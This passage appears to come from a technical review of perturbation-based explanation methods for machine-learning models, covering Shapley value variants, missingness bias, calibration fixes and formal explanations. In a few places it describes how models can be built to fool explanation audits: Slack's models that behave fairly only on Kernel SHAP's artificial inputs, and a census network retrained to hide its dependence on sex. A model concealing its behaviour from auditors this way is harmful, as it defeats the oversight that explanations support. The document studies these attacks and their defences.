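Frye and colleagues think that two models which behave identically on real data should get the same explanation. Conditional replacement guarantees this because it evaluates the model only on such data, but marginal replacement does not guarantee it. For example, because the coins always match, the function x1 + 10(x1 − x2) always has the same output as x1. Its conditional scores are still (1/4, 1/4), but its marginal scores are (5.5, −5).

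A defender of marginal replacement can accept this, because the second function does respond to x2. Given (1, 0), it returns 11 instead of 1. But the data don't determine the coefficient 10, since any multiple of x1 − x2 fits equally well. Marginal scores can therefore reflect accidents of training that never affect the function's output in use.

Marginal scores can also reflect deliberate concealment. Frye and colleagues trained a network on the census records of about 49,000 people to predict whether income exceeds $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when only sex changed. The adjusted network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but its marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar.

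Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage of conditional replacement because it reveals a dependence that the marginal score misses. For Sundararajan and Najmi's auditor, the same property is a defect. The auditor may want to know whether the model responds to sex itself, or whether its predictions carry information about sex through other features. The adjusted network passes the first check and probably fails the second, so no single score can represent both results.

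Frye and colleagues also tested whether explanations identify the right features. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. An isolation forest, a model that detects anomalies with random decision trees, classified every point correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features got the five highest scores.

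Marginal replacement failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement failed because combining features from a point near 0 with features from a point near 1 creates a new outlier, and the forest responds to it. This seems stronger evidence than the axioms, because the experimenters knew which features made each point unusual. But they also knew the exact distribution of the data and could sample from it. With real data, conditional replacement would also suffer from estimation error.

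The drug survey shows more clearly what conditional scores measure. A random forest used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. Frye and colleagues also trained 1,024 separate forests, one for each subset of the answers, and credited each answer with the accuracy it added. These credits agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. For a well-fitted model, then, a conditional score indicates how well a feature predicts the label, which is useful to know but describes the survey more than the particular forest.

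### Choosing by purpose, and the objections to both

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the goal. They recommend marginal replacement for finding out what a particular model does, and conditional replacement for using a model to learn about the world. They think that most uses of explainable AI have the first goal.

Their example of the first kind is a model that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is a good illustration but a weak test, because the model was a logistic regression, and setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal score.

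For the second kind, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40, because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. They also found that an elastic net, a linear model that keeps correlated features together, spreads the credit by itself, so a biologist could get some of the same benefit by changing the model and keeping marginal replacement.

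*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) keeps the same division between loans and gene expression and decomposes the Shapley value so that one framework covers both versions.

The loan case is less clear than it looks, because an applicant can rarely change one feature alone. Paying off a debt, for example, may also change a credit score. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that "interventional" scores ignore causal links between features in the real world, and proposes including them. In the coin example, this gives (1/2, 0) if x1 causes x2, and (1/4, 1/4) if x2 causes x1, because changing x2 in the world then also changes x1 and therefore the output. This method requires knowing the direction of causation.

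Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to both kinds of replacement. Conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. If the analyst explains the coin model with x1 alone, x1 scores 1/2. Listing its copy x2 as well cuts this to 1/4, and listing a third copy cuts it to 1/6, although the model and its predictions do not change. Two auditors checking the same model for fairness could therefore disagree because only one of them listed a proxy for the sensitive feature.

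An analyst could treat copies as a single feature, but real features are rarely exact copies, so the analyst has to judge which ones to group. Frye and co-workers had earlier suggested adding causes before their effects, which gives (1/2, 0) in the coin example if x1 is the cause. Kumar and colleagues reply that the scores then depend heavily on what the analyst knows about causes.

Marginal replacement can break relationships between features. Suppose a model has three inputs, and the third is always the product of the first two. If we keep the first two and draw the third from another record, it will almost never equal their product. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, but its outputs on them still affect the scores. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the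 explanations look fair.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two kinds of score isn't a flaw if each answers a sensible question. That seems right, and in the coin example marginal replacement is arguably more faithful, because the computation doesn't use x2. But matching the score to the purpose doesn't make an impossible input informative or determine which features the analyst should list.

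The dispute over whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values is still open. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the debate ongoing, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the marginal one aside.

### Perturbing at right angles to the data

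Vu and colleagues share Frye and colleagues' concern about unrealistic inputs, but their method, EMaP, deliberately moves inputs off the data. It assumes that the data lies near a low-dimensional surface and pushes inputs slightly off that surface at right angles. Vu and colleagues argue that this distorts the overall shape of the data least. For example, if two points 1 unit apart each move by 0.1 in opposite directions along the line joining them, the distance between them changes by 0.2. If they each move by 0.1 at right angles to that line, the distance changes by at most about 0.02. Their theorem shows that for whole sets of points and small enough shifts, the worst shift along the surface distorts distances at least as much as any shift at right angles to it.

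The algorithm first learns a map from the training data to two or three dimensions. It then picks a set of pivots, consisting of the input to be explained and a few examples from each class, and fits a flat approximation to the surface around each one. Next it draws random noise, subtracts the part that lies along the flat approximation, and adds the rest to the pivot:

x′ = x + noise − projection of the noise onto the local surface

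LIME then uses these inputs in place of its own, with distances measured in the low-dimensional map.

If we let the inputs take values between 0 and 1, the coin example shows why the pivots matter. The data lies on the line x1 = x2. Moving along that line changes both features equally, so a linear fit can determine only that their coefficients add up to 1. Moving at right angles to it raises one feature and lowers the other, which determines only that the first coefficient is 1 larger than the second. Perturbations around both (0, 0) and (1, 1) supply both constraints, so the fit returns the correct coefficients, 1 and 0. EMaP therefore gives the copy no credit, even though it is designed to take the data manifold into account.

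Vu and colleagues tested EMaP on text, tables and small images:

- **Text:** On four sets of product reviews, they explained sparse linear models whose nonzero coefficients show which words matter. EMaP improved LIME's precision and recall on all four.
- **Images:** On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), keeping the 40 or 80 highest-scoring pixels and adding noise to the rest preserved the prediction more reliably with EMaP. When they erased the top 20% of pixels, EMaP did about as well as LIME on MNIST and better on Fashion-MNIST.
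- **Attack:** The kind of detector used in Slack's attack easily recognised the perturbed images that LIME and SHAP produce, and did much worse on EMaP's.

Learning the map took about four minutes for 60,000 images. After that, an MNIST explanation took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.8 for LIME.

The image perturbations were tiny, with a noise radius of 0.0001 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. EMaP therefore measures how a model responds to slight changes rather than to a missing feature. The small size may also explain part of EMaP's advantage against the detector, since SHAP replaces whole features with averages. Vu and colleagues concede that the surface could be very hard to find for more complex data, and none of their image tests used full-sized photographs.

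### The route as well as the replacement

The steps between the original and the replacement can change the result, even when both are fixed. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compares pairs of pictures that show the same object against different backgrounds. Both pictures start as the same blurred image and gradually become clear. At each stage, the method records the difference between the model's scores for the two pictures.

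If the final difference is substantial, earlier differences count as evidence when they are in the same direction and as contradiction when they are in the opposite direction. If the final difference is negligible, every difference along the way counts as fragility. For example, a difference of −0.2 halfway through is contradiction if the final difference is 0.3, but fragility if the final difference is 0.01. The three amounts always add up to the total size of the response.

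You's audit of 72 image classifiers kept both final pictures the same and changed only the route. On one route the whole image cleared gradually, and on the other it appeared patch by patch. Compared with the gradual route, the patch route raised both the total response and contradiction about 1.8 times and more than quadrupled fragility, but evidence barely changed.

The route also affected comparisons between models. You's rankings of the classifiers by total response correlated at only 0.17 between the two routes for one kind of background swap and 0.26 for another. Rankings by evidence correlated at 0.86 and 0.77. A model that reacts more to a perturbation therefore does not necessarily rely more on what changed.

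This experiment varies the route but not the distribution that supplies the replacement, so its results can't settle the choice between marginal and conditional scores. They are probably relevant to any method that averages over partly masked inputs, as Shapley values and RISE do. Fragility also seems to be a real property of the models. Among pairs with a negligible final difference, it predicted which ones reacted to a separate set of background corruptions with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.433 for total response, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a high fragility score could result from an unrealistic intermediate image or from a picture close to the boundary between two classes, and the score alone can't be used to tell which.

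## What goes wrong when a perturbed input is unlike the training data?

Suppose covering part of a photograph with a grey square lowers a network's dog score from 0.9 to 0.4. The square may have hidden evidence that the network uses. But the training pictures contained no grey squares, so a square may also lower the score wherever it is placed. The drop of 0.5 is consistent with either explanation. Training never fitted the network's behaviour on such out-of-distribution inputs, and Sarpong and Commey call that behaviour "extrapolation, not interpretation".

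### Lost information or an unfamiliar input?

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much of the accuracy lost under perturbation comes from missing information and how much from artefacts. They ranked the pixels of ImageNet photographs by importance and blurred them, once starting with the most important and once with the least. Blurring unimportant pixels removes little information, so the accuracy lost that way gives a rough upper limit on the damage from artefacts. They corrected this limit for differences between the two sets of masks by applying masks from other images. With up to 20% of the pixels blurred, the limit was low enough to rank four gradient-based explanation methods. The estimate assumes that the two kinds of damage add up, and that a mask from another image causes artefacts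 as strong as the image's own mask does.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this framing. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. Asking how the model would have responded if it had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

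Their own objection is that the explanation then depends on things people don't expect it to. Suppose someone trains BERT, a language model, to rate the sentiment of single words, and explains each rating by swapping the word for a placeholder token. The placeholder never appears in the sentiment data, so its score depends largely on random starting weights and training settings. If two copies of the model both score "good" at 0.9, but one scores the placeholder at 0.5 and the other at 0.8, the importance of "good" is 0.4 in the first copy and 0.1 in the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

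This seems the better argument because it applies even when the cause of the drop is not in doubt. It also explains why the problem matters to someone who cares about only one copy, since the placeholder's score affects every explanation even though it doesn't affect any real predictions.

### Masks that exploit the network

Searching for a mask can make this problem worse, because the search selects for whatever lowers the score most. When Fong and Vedaldi ran such a search with too few constraints on a picture of a cup, the mask formed structured swirls along the rim. On another picture, it left a pole in place and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky. Constant colours and noise led to such masks more easily than blur because they can create strong contrasts.

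Fong and Vedaldi tested the smoother, coarser masks described earlier by reducing them to plain shapes and applying these to 5,000 images. The scores fell quickly whether they filled the shapes with blur, constant colour or noise, although the search for the masks had used only blur. So the masks' effect doesn't depend on fine detail or on one kind of filler, but a plain grey shape can still be an unfamiliar input.

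They also ran the search on adversarial images, which contain a faint added pattern that makes the network choose the wrong class. Applying the resulting masks restored the network's original label for about 41% of 5,000 images. The search evidently responds to patterns that people can barely see, which helps detect attacks but is a risk when explaining an ordinary prediction.

### Missingness bias in image classifiers

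In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues studied how the filler itself distorts predictions, which they call missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet images. A convolutional network slides filters over a complete grid of pixels, so each removed patch had to be filled, and they used black. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a vector that also records the patch's position. It can process any number of tokens, so they dropped the tokens for removed patches.

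With half of each image removed, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled one flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was removed, its new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones. ViT-S kept its original predictions much longer, and when they changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

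The kind of mistake is more informative here than the number of mistakes. Lost information could explain why ResNet-50 would mistake a flatworm for a sea slug, but a prediction of "crossword puzzle" suggests that it was responding to the black squares. Using average or random colours instead of black had much the same effect. Blur caused less bias, but it also removes less information, since Jain and colleagues could still tell roughly what the object was in fully blurred images.

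Some of ViT-S's advantage comes from its architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out image patches instead of dropping their tokens, ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with tokens dropped. A transformer trained on whole images has never processed an image with half its tokens missing either, so dropping them isn't obviously harmless. The best evidence that it is harmless is that retraining both networks with half the patches removed changed ResNet-50's behaviour a great deal and ViT-S's hardly at all. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same contrast between the two kinds of network, but only on a few example images.

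Missingness bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. The explanations for ResNet-50 agreed little more than random ones would. Those for ViT-S agreed perfectly, but only because tokens were dropped and no filler colour was used, so their agreement is not evidence that they were correct.

In a second test, Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. On ResNet-50, neither LIME's ranking nor a version of Fong and Vedaldi's masks did better than a random ranking. On ViT-S, the model's own LIME ranking clearly beat the random one. The ResNet-50 explanations may still have had some value, because the test also blacks out patches, so the bias could have distorted the explanations, the test or both. After ResNet-50 was retrained with missing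 patches, its own LIME ranking beat the random one.

### Missing words, and training a model to expect them

Deleting a word from a sentence may produce a sentence unlike anything in the training data. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. They trained ten copies of each on two classification tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and used the remaining accuracy as a sign of how similar the inputs were to the training data.

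The placeholder token and the attention mask, which stops the network from attending to the removed words, did best. Replacing a word's vector with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the placeholder. Filling the gaps with words from a language model and averaging the predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because this conditional replacement is supposed to keep inputs realistic. However, the comparison was uneven because, to save computing time, Hase and colleagues tested this method with one random mask per input, while the others used a majority vote over ten.

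Their remedy is to train the model on masked inputs from the start. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text with only 5% to 50% of its tokens kept and the label unchanged. This raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the removal methods they retrained with. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

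Training this way also changed how explanations scored. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that a random search had picked lowered the standard model's confidence by 56 points, but the mask-trained model's by only 32. Hase and colleagues attribute such gaps to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easy to push a standard model's confidence to an extreme. Another possible explanation is that a model trained to manage with few words learns to spread its reliance over more of them, so removing any given set matters less. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each effect contributes.

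### Calibration under perturbation

A model's confidence can also be too high or too low. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) show in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* how poor calibration on perturbed inputs distorts explanations.

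They start with the predictive power of a feature set S, which is how much the model's average loss falls when it receives the features in S instead of a fully perturbed input. The loss is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Writing f_S for the model's output when it keeps only S, f_∅ for its output when it keeps nothing, and Y for the true label, they prove that

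predictive power of S = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S)

- **Baseline bias, D(P_Y ‖ f_∅):** the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions, from the true class frequencies to the model's output on a fully perturbed input. An ideal empty input would make the model output those frequencies.
- **Mutual information, I(f_S; Y):** how much the output for S reduces uncertainty about the label.
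- **Calibration error, CE(f_S):** the average KL divergence between the true label frequencies, given the model's output, and the output itself.

The formula holds because the average loss for S equals the uncertainty about the label, minus the mutual information, plus the calibration error. The first term has this simple form when the fully perturbed input is always the same, as it is with a fixed replacement value. A fully blurred photograph, by contrast, still carries some information about the label.

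Poor calibration can make useful features look harmful, even when the model's guesses stay the same. In an example where half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, the model gives each class 1/2 when it receives nothing, so the baseline bias is zero. With the features in S, its guess is right 80% of the time. If it reports 80% confidence, the calibration error is zero and the predictive power is the mutual information, 0.19 (in natural logarithms). If it makes the same guesses with 99% confidence, the calibration error is 0.43 and the predictive power is −0.24.

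Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, corrects the confidence by adapting temperature scaling. Ordinary temperature scaling divides a network's raw class scores by a number T before the softmax, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In the example, T = 3.3 turns 99% into 80%. ReCalX fits a separate temperature for each level of perturbation, such as 0–10% of features replaced, 10–20% and so on. It picks the temperatures that minimise the loss on perturbed versions of 200 labelled examples. The scaling doesn't change the order of the classes for any given input, so the predicted label stays the same.

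The table gives the largest calibration error at any level of perturbation.

| Model and perturbation | Uncorrected | One temperature, fitted on intact inputs | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Vision transformer, zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ResNet50, blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| Vision transformer, blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Tabular ResNet on credit data, mean values | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

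The single temperature made the vision transformer worse, so calibration on intact inputs doesn't carry over to perturbed ones. ReCalX helped in every case, though barely on the credit data.

There is also some evidence that the explanations improved. Decker and colleagues removed the three features with the highest Shapley values from an electricity dataset and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original one. Explanations of image classifiers also became more stable under tiny changes to the input. For LIME on the vision transformer with zeros, average sensitivity fell from 1.50 to 1.16. Stability is weaker evidence than the retraining result, because even a useless explanation would be stable if it never changed.

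A side effect of the formula is that a Shapley value can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose removing such a feature moves the input from a level with T = 1 to one with T = 3.3. The raw scores stay the same, but the probability falls from 99% to 80%, and the feature's Shapley value can include part of that fall. More levels would make each step smaller without removing the problem.

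### The bound for a single explanation

Calibration describes a model's behaviour over many inputs, so it isn't obvious what it implies for one explanation. Decker and colleagues offer a bound. Let φ be the explanation's scores for d features, and φ* the scores it would give if the model were calibrated under every mask. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) · Σ_i (φ_i − φ*_i)² ≤ 2 · CE_max + √(8 ln(1/δ))

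where CE_max is the largest calibration error under any mask. At δ = 0.05 the second term is about 4.90. But a Shapley value of a probability lies between −1 and 1, so two such values differ by at most 2, and the left side can never exceed 4. The bound is therefore uninformative at the usual 95% confidence, even for a perfectly calibrated model. It can drop below 4 only when δ is above about 0.135.

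The first term is more useful alone. For Shapley values, Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, implies that the squared difference averaged over all inputs is at most 2 · CE_max. For ResNet50 with zeros, the table's figures would put that limit at 0.84 before ReCalX and 0.03 after. The true limits are at least as high, because the table pools many masks at each level and the theorem uses the worst single mask. The case for ReCalX on individual predictions therefore rests mostly on the experiments, not the theorem.

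### Comparing the repairs

ReCalX can't correct a wrong prediction. If black patches make ResNet-50 classify a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a higher temperature lowers the model's confidence, but it still predicts "crossword puzzle".

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a stronger correction, MCal. It replaces the raw class scores z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector, both fitted so that the output for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the unmasked input. This correction can change which class scores highest. In one of their examples, a classifier finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when a mask covers irrelevant areas but leaves the tumour visible.

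Sridhar and colleagues compared repairs on eight medical datasets, measuring how much masking shifted the overall frequencies of the predicted classes. MCal often matched or beat retraining with masks, although retraining did best on the brain scans. Changing the filler gave inconsistent results. The built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, made the bias worse on two datasets.

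These results are encouraging for a method that takes so little computation, but the measure has two faults. It uses only totals, so a model that gave the right number of tumour diagnoses to the wrong patients would score perfectly. It also counts every shift in those totals as bias. If a mask hides half of each scan, it will hide some tumours, so more "healthy" predictions are reasonable.

| Repair | What it changes | What it requires | Main weakness |
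|---|---|---|---|
| Better filler | The perturbed input | Sometimes a generative model | Can restore or distort evidence |
| Dropped tokens or attention masks | Which parts the network processes | Access to a transformer's internals | Unavailable for ordinary convolutional networks |
| Training with masks | All the weights | Training data and computing time | Produces a different model |
| ReCalX | Confidence at each level of perturbation | Labelled examples and raw class scores | Leaves wrong labels in place |
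| MCal | Class scores, possibly the label | Raw scores for complete and masked inputs | Can overfit when there are many classes |

For a transformer, dropping tokens or masking attention looks like the best first step, since it leaves the weights unchanged and did well in both Jain's and Hase's experiments. For a convolutional network, the evidence favours training with masks if that is feasible. Recalibration suits a model that nobody can retrain. Generated fillers have the weakest support of these options, and as Sarpong and Commey point out, they add a second model that needs checking.

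### Is the repaired model still the one to explain?

A retrained network has different weights, so an explanation of it may be wrong about the original. Jain and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer dropping tokens to retraining. Hase and colleagues avoid the problem by deploying the mask-trained model itself, so the model being explained is the one in use. This works for a developer who hasn't yet released a model, but not for an auditor who must explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

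Recalibration changes the model less, but it still changes the probabilities. Decker and colleagues argue that ReCalX preserves the original model because the labels and the information in its outputs stay the same. That is enough for explaining which features help the model identify the right class, but not for explaining the decisions of a lender who refuses everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20%, because changing the probabilities could move people across the threshold. The lender needs an explanation of the uncorrected probability, however badly calibrated it is. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, but defend it by showing that accuracy doesn't suffer.

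Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a repaired model behaves like the original. The census network that Frye and colleagues adjusted kept its accuracy but responded differently to a change in the sex feature. An auditor using a repaired model should at least report the original's scores alongside the repaired ones, and treat a large disagreement as a sign that the explanation depends on the repair. A model can also behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones, so perturbation audits alone cannot certify it.

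## What does it mean for a perturbation to preserve the label?

Perturbing an input can change a network's class probabilities a great deal without changing the predicted label, so "label-preserving" is ambiguous. It can mean that the top class stays the same, that the score of that class also stays above a threshold or near its original value, or that the whole set of class probabilities is preserved. Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for wolf and 0.1 for cat, and a perturbation changes these to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The top class and its score are unchanged, but the KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.22, and the difference matters to anyone trying to explain the wolf probability.

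A probability threshold above 1/2 guarantees that the label remains the top class, because the probabilities sum to 1. With a lower threshold, another class can overtake it. For example, the probability of "dog" can stay at 0.4 while the probability of "wolf" rises to 0.5.

It also matters how many replacements the requirement covers. The toy rule outputs 1 if x1 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), it gives these results:

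| Features kept | Output with zeros in the gaps | Output with ones in the gaps | Chance of output 1 with coin flips in the gaps | Output 1 for every replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 3/8 | no |
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | no |
| x2 or x3 alone | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | no |
| x2 and x3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | no |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| x1 and x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

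Replacing the inputs outside the set with ones changes nothing, because they were already 1, so even the empty set looks sufficient. A set that preserves the output under every replacement must contain x1, because setting x1 to 0 changes the output. It must also contain x2 or x3, because setting both to 0 changes the output. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, so there can be more than one correct explanation even when the model, the input and the definition are fixed.

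### The model's label and the true label

In data augmentation, a change is "label-preserving" if it leaves the true answer the same. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the altered copy can be added to the training examples with its original label, whatever any network predicts. Explanation methods instead use the label the model predicts, even if it is wrong.

Research on robustness uses both the true label and the network's predicted label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a network locally robust at an input if it predicts the true label everywhere near that input. But they define the maximal safe radius using the predicted label, as the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. The two labels are the same when the network classifies the original input correctly.

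Perturbations that preserve only one of the labels can reveal faults. If only the model's label changes, the model has responded to a change that should not have affected its output. The model's label can also stay the same when the true label changes, which means the model did not use information it should have used.

### Holding for one replacement

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the class score at or above a threshold when all other features are set to average values. Their search masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the score least. It then restores features in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. It masks each set it finds and searches the remaining features for another, stopping when those features can no longer bring the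 score up to the threshold.

The resulting sets never overlap, which keeps the list short but can hide alternatives. On the toy rule, with zeros as the replacement, the search finds either {x1, x2} or {x1, x3}, depending on how it breaks a tie. It then masks x1, so it can't find the other set. A user would see only one of x2 and x3 and might conclude that the other played no part.

The sets seem to reflect particular models. Carter and colleagues trained two kinds of network to rate the aroma of beers from written reviews, and a set that sufficed for one was typically not enough for the other. Sentences that a person had marked as describing the aroma also often failed to preserve a network's decision.

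### Holding for most replacements

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, use rules instead of LIME's weighted sums. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the words "not" and "bad" are both present. The precision of a rule A is the probability that the top class stays the same when random values replace everything the rule doesn't fix:

precision(A) = P[f(z) = f(x)], with z drawn from D given that A holds

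Here f(x) is the predicted label, and D is the distribution of altered inputs. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Among anchors, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, which is the probability that the rule applies to a random draw from D. On the toy rule with coin flips, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} both have precision 1 and coverage 1/4. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would make x1 alone an anchor, with precision 3/4 and coverage 1/2.

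The algorithm estimates precision by sampling, so the threshold holds only with a chosen probability. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the method, states this formally. The algorithm builds rules one condition at a time, keeps several good candidates, and uses most of its samples on the ones that are hard to tell apart.

The meaning of the guarantee depends on D. The original method replaces missing words with similar words of the same part of speech. *A Sea of Words* (2022) notes that the default code inserts a placeholder token instead, so a rule with 95% precision in the software might not have it under the published definition. For photographs, the method keeps some patches and superimposes another picture on the rest, which Ribeiro and colleagues concede is quite unrealistic.

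They tested anchors on 26 people who had studied machine learning, asking them to predict what a model would do on new inputs or to answer "I don't know". On one set of questions about a picture, 93.0% of people's predictions were right after they saw one anchor, compared with 57.5% after one LIME explanation. But people who saw the anchor made predictions on only 31.9% of the questions, compared with 71.5% for LIME. On data about reoffending, the two groups were about equally accurate. The study suggests that anchors help people know when an explanation applies. It isn't direct evidence of faithfulness, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg give against measuring faithfulness by human performance.

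Requiring only that the top class stay the same can produce long anchors for inputs near a decision boundary. In one example, a model predicted a high income with probability 0.57, and the anchor needed nine of the person's twelve features because almost any change flipped the label. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such a case.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, track the score instead of the label. They define the distortion of a set S as

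D(S) = E[½ · (f(x) − f(y))²]

where f is now the class score, and y keeps the features in S and takes random values elsewhere. They look for the smallest set whose distortion stays within a tolerance. For the toy rule, distortion is half the probability that the output changes, so it is 1/8 for {x1} and 5/16 for the empty set. With a tolerance below 1/8 the smallest set has two features, from 1/8 up to 5/16 it has one, and beyond that it is empty.

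Distortion increases whether the score rises or falls, while a threshold only detects a fall. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) measures distortion between whole outputs, so it can detect the change from wolf to cat in the photograph.

### Holding for every replacement

A sample of replacements can miss one that changes the prediction. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a hypothetical skin-disease model whose explanation lists only features of the patient's lesions. If patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation is wrong and may hide a bias.

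In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) require the features in an explanation to guarantee the label whatever values the other features take. Logicians call a minimal set of such features a prime implicant, and in this field it is usually called an abductive explanation. The basic algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn. A solver checks whether any values of the dropped features could change the label while the remaining features stay fixed. If so, the algorithm restores the feature it just dropped.

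If the algorithm tries the toy rule's features in the order x1, x2, x3, it keeps x1, drops x2, and then has to keep x3. If it tries x3 before x2, it returns {x1, x2} instead. Ignatiev and colleagues give an example in which the alternative explanations share no features. A model outputs 1 if at least one of two whole numbers is positive, so for the input (3, 2), either number alone is a complete explanation.

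Requiring the prediction to hold for every possible value of the left-out features can be too strict, because it includes inputs that no one will ever encounter. VeriX requires the prediction to hold only while each left-out feature stays within ε of its original value. For each feature in the explanation, it also returns a counterexample, an altered input that changes the prediction. For a handwritten 2, the explanation includes part of the blank background as well as the strokes, since ink in the wrong place could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

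The explanation depends strongly on the size of ε. If no change within ε can alter the prediction, the explanation is empty, which may happen when a network is very robust. If changing any one feature within ε is enough to alter the prediction, the explanation is the entire input. With a small ε, the explanation shows only that slight changes to the other features don't matter, not what would happen without those features.

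Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) use similar guarantees to produce importance scores in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*. Their method, EVA, bounds the largest lead that another class could gain over the predicted one under any allowed perturbation. A feature's importance is how much this bound falls when the feature is held fixed.

Redundancy is a problem here too. If perturbations can set any of the toy rule's inputs to 0 or 1, the output can still reach 0 when any single feature is fixed. Each feature therefore scores 0 on its own, even with exact bounds, although the group {x1, x2} gets the maximum score.

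The table classifies the main methods by what they preserve and for which replacements they preserve it. It omits EVA because EVA returns scores instead of a set.

| What must stay the same | One replacement | Most replacements, or the average | Every replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class | Input reduction (described below) | Anchors | Abductive explanations; VeriX, within a distance ε |
| Score of that class | Sufficient input subsets; the preservation game | Rate-distortion explanations (2019) | VeriX for numerical outputs, within a distance ε |
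| Whole output | | Rate-distortion explanations (2021) | |

### Making verified explanations faster

VeriX makes one solver call per feature, and each call gets slower as the network grows. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which finds smaller sets of features in less time. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) goes further by dropping many features at once.

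Dropping features in groups is risky when some are redundant, as x2 and x3 are in the toy rule. FAME computes a limit on how much each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead over every other class. If the limits for a group add up to no more than the lead, FAME can drop the group. The limits can overestimate the reduction, so FAME may keep features that an exact solver would drop.

The table gives the average number of features kept and the time per explanation. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

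| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
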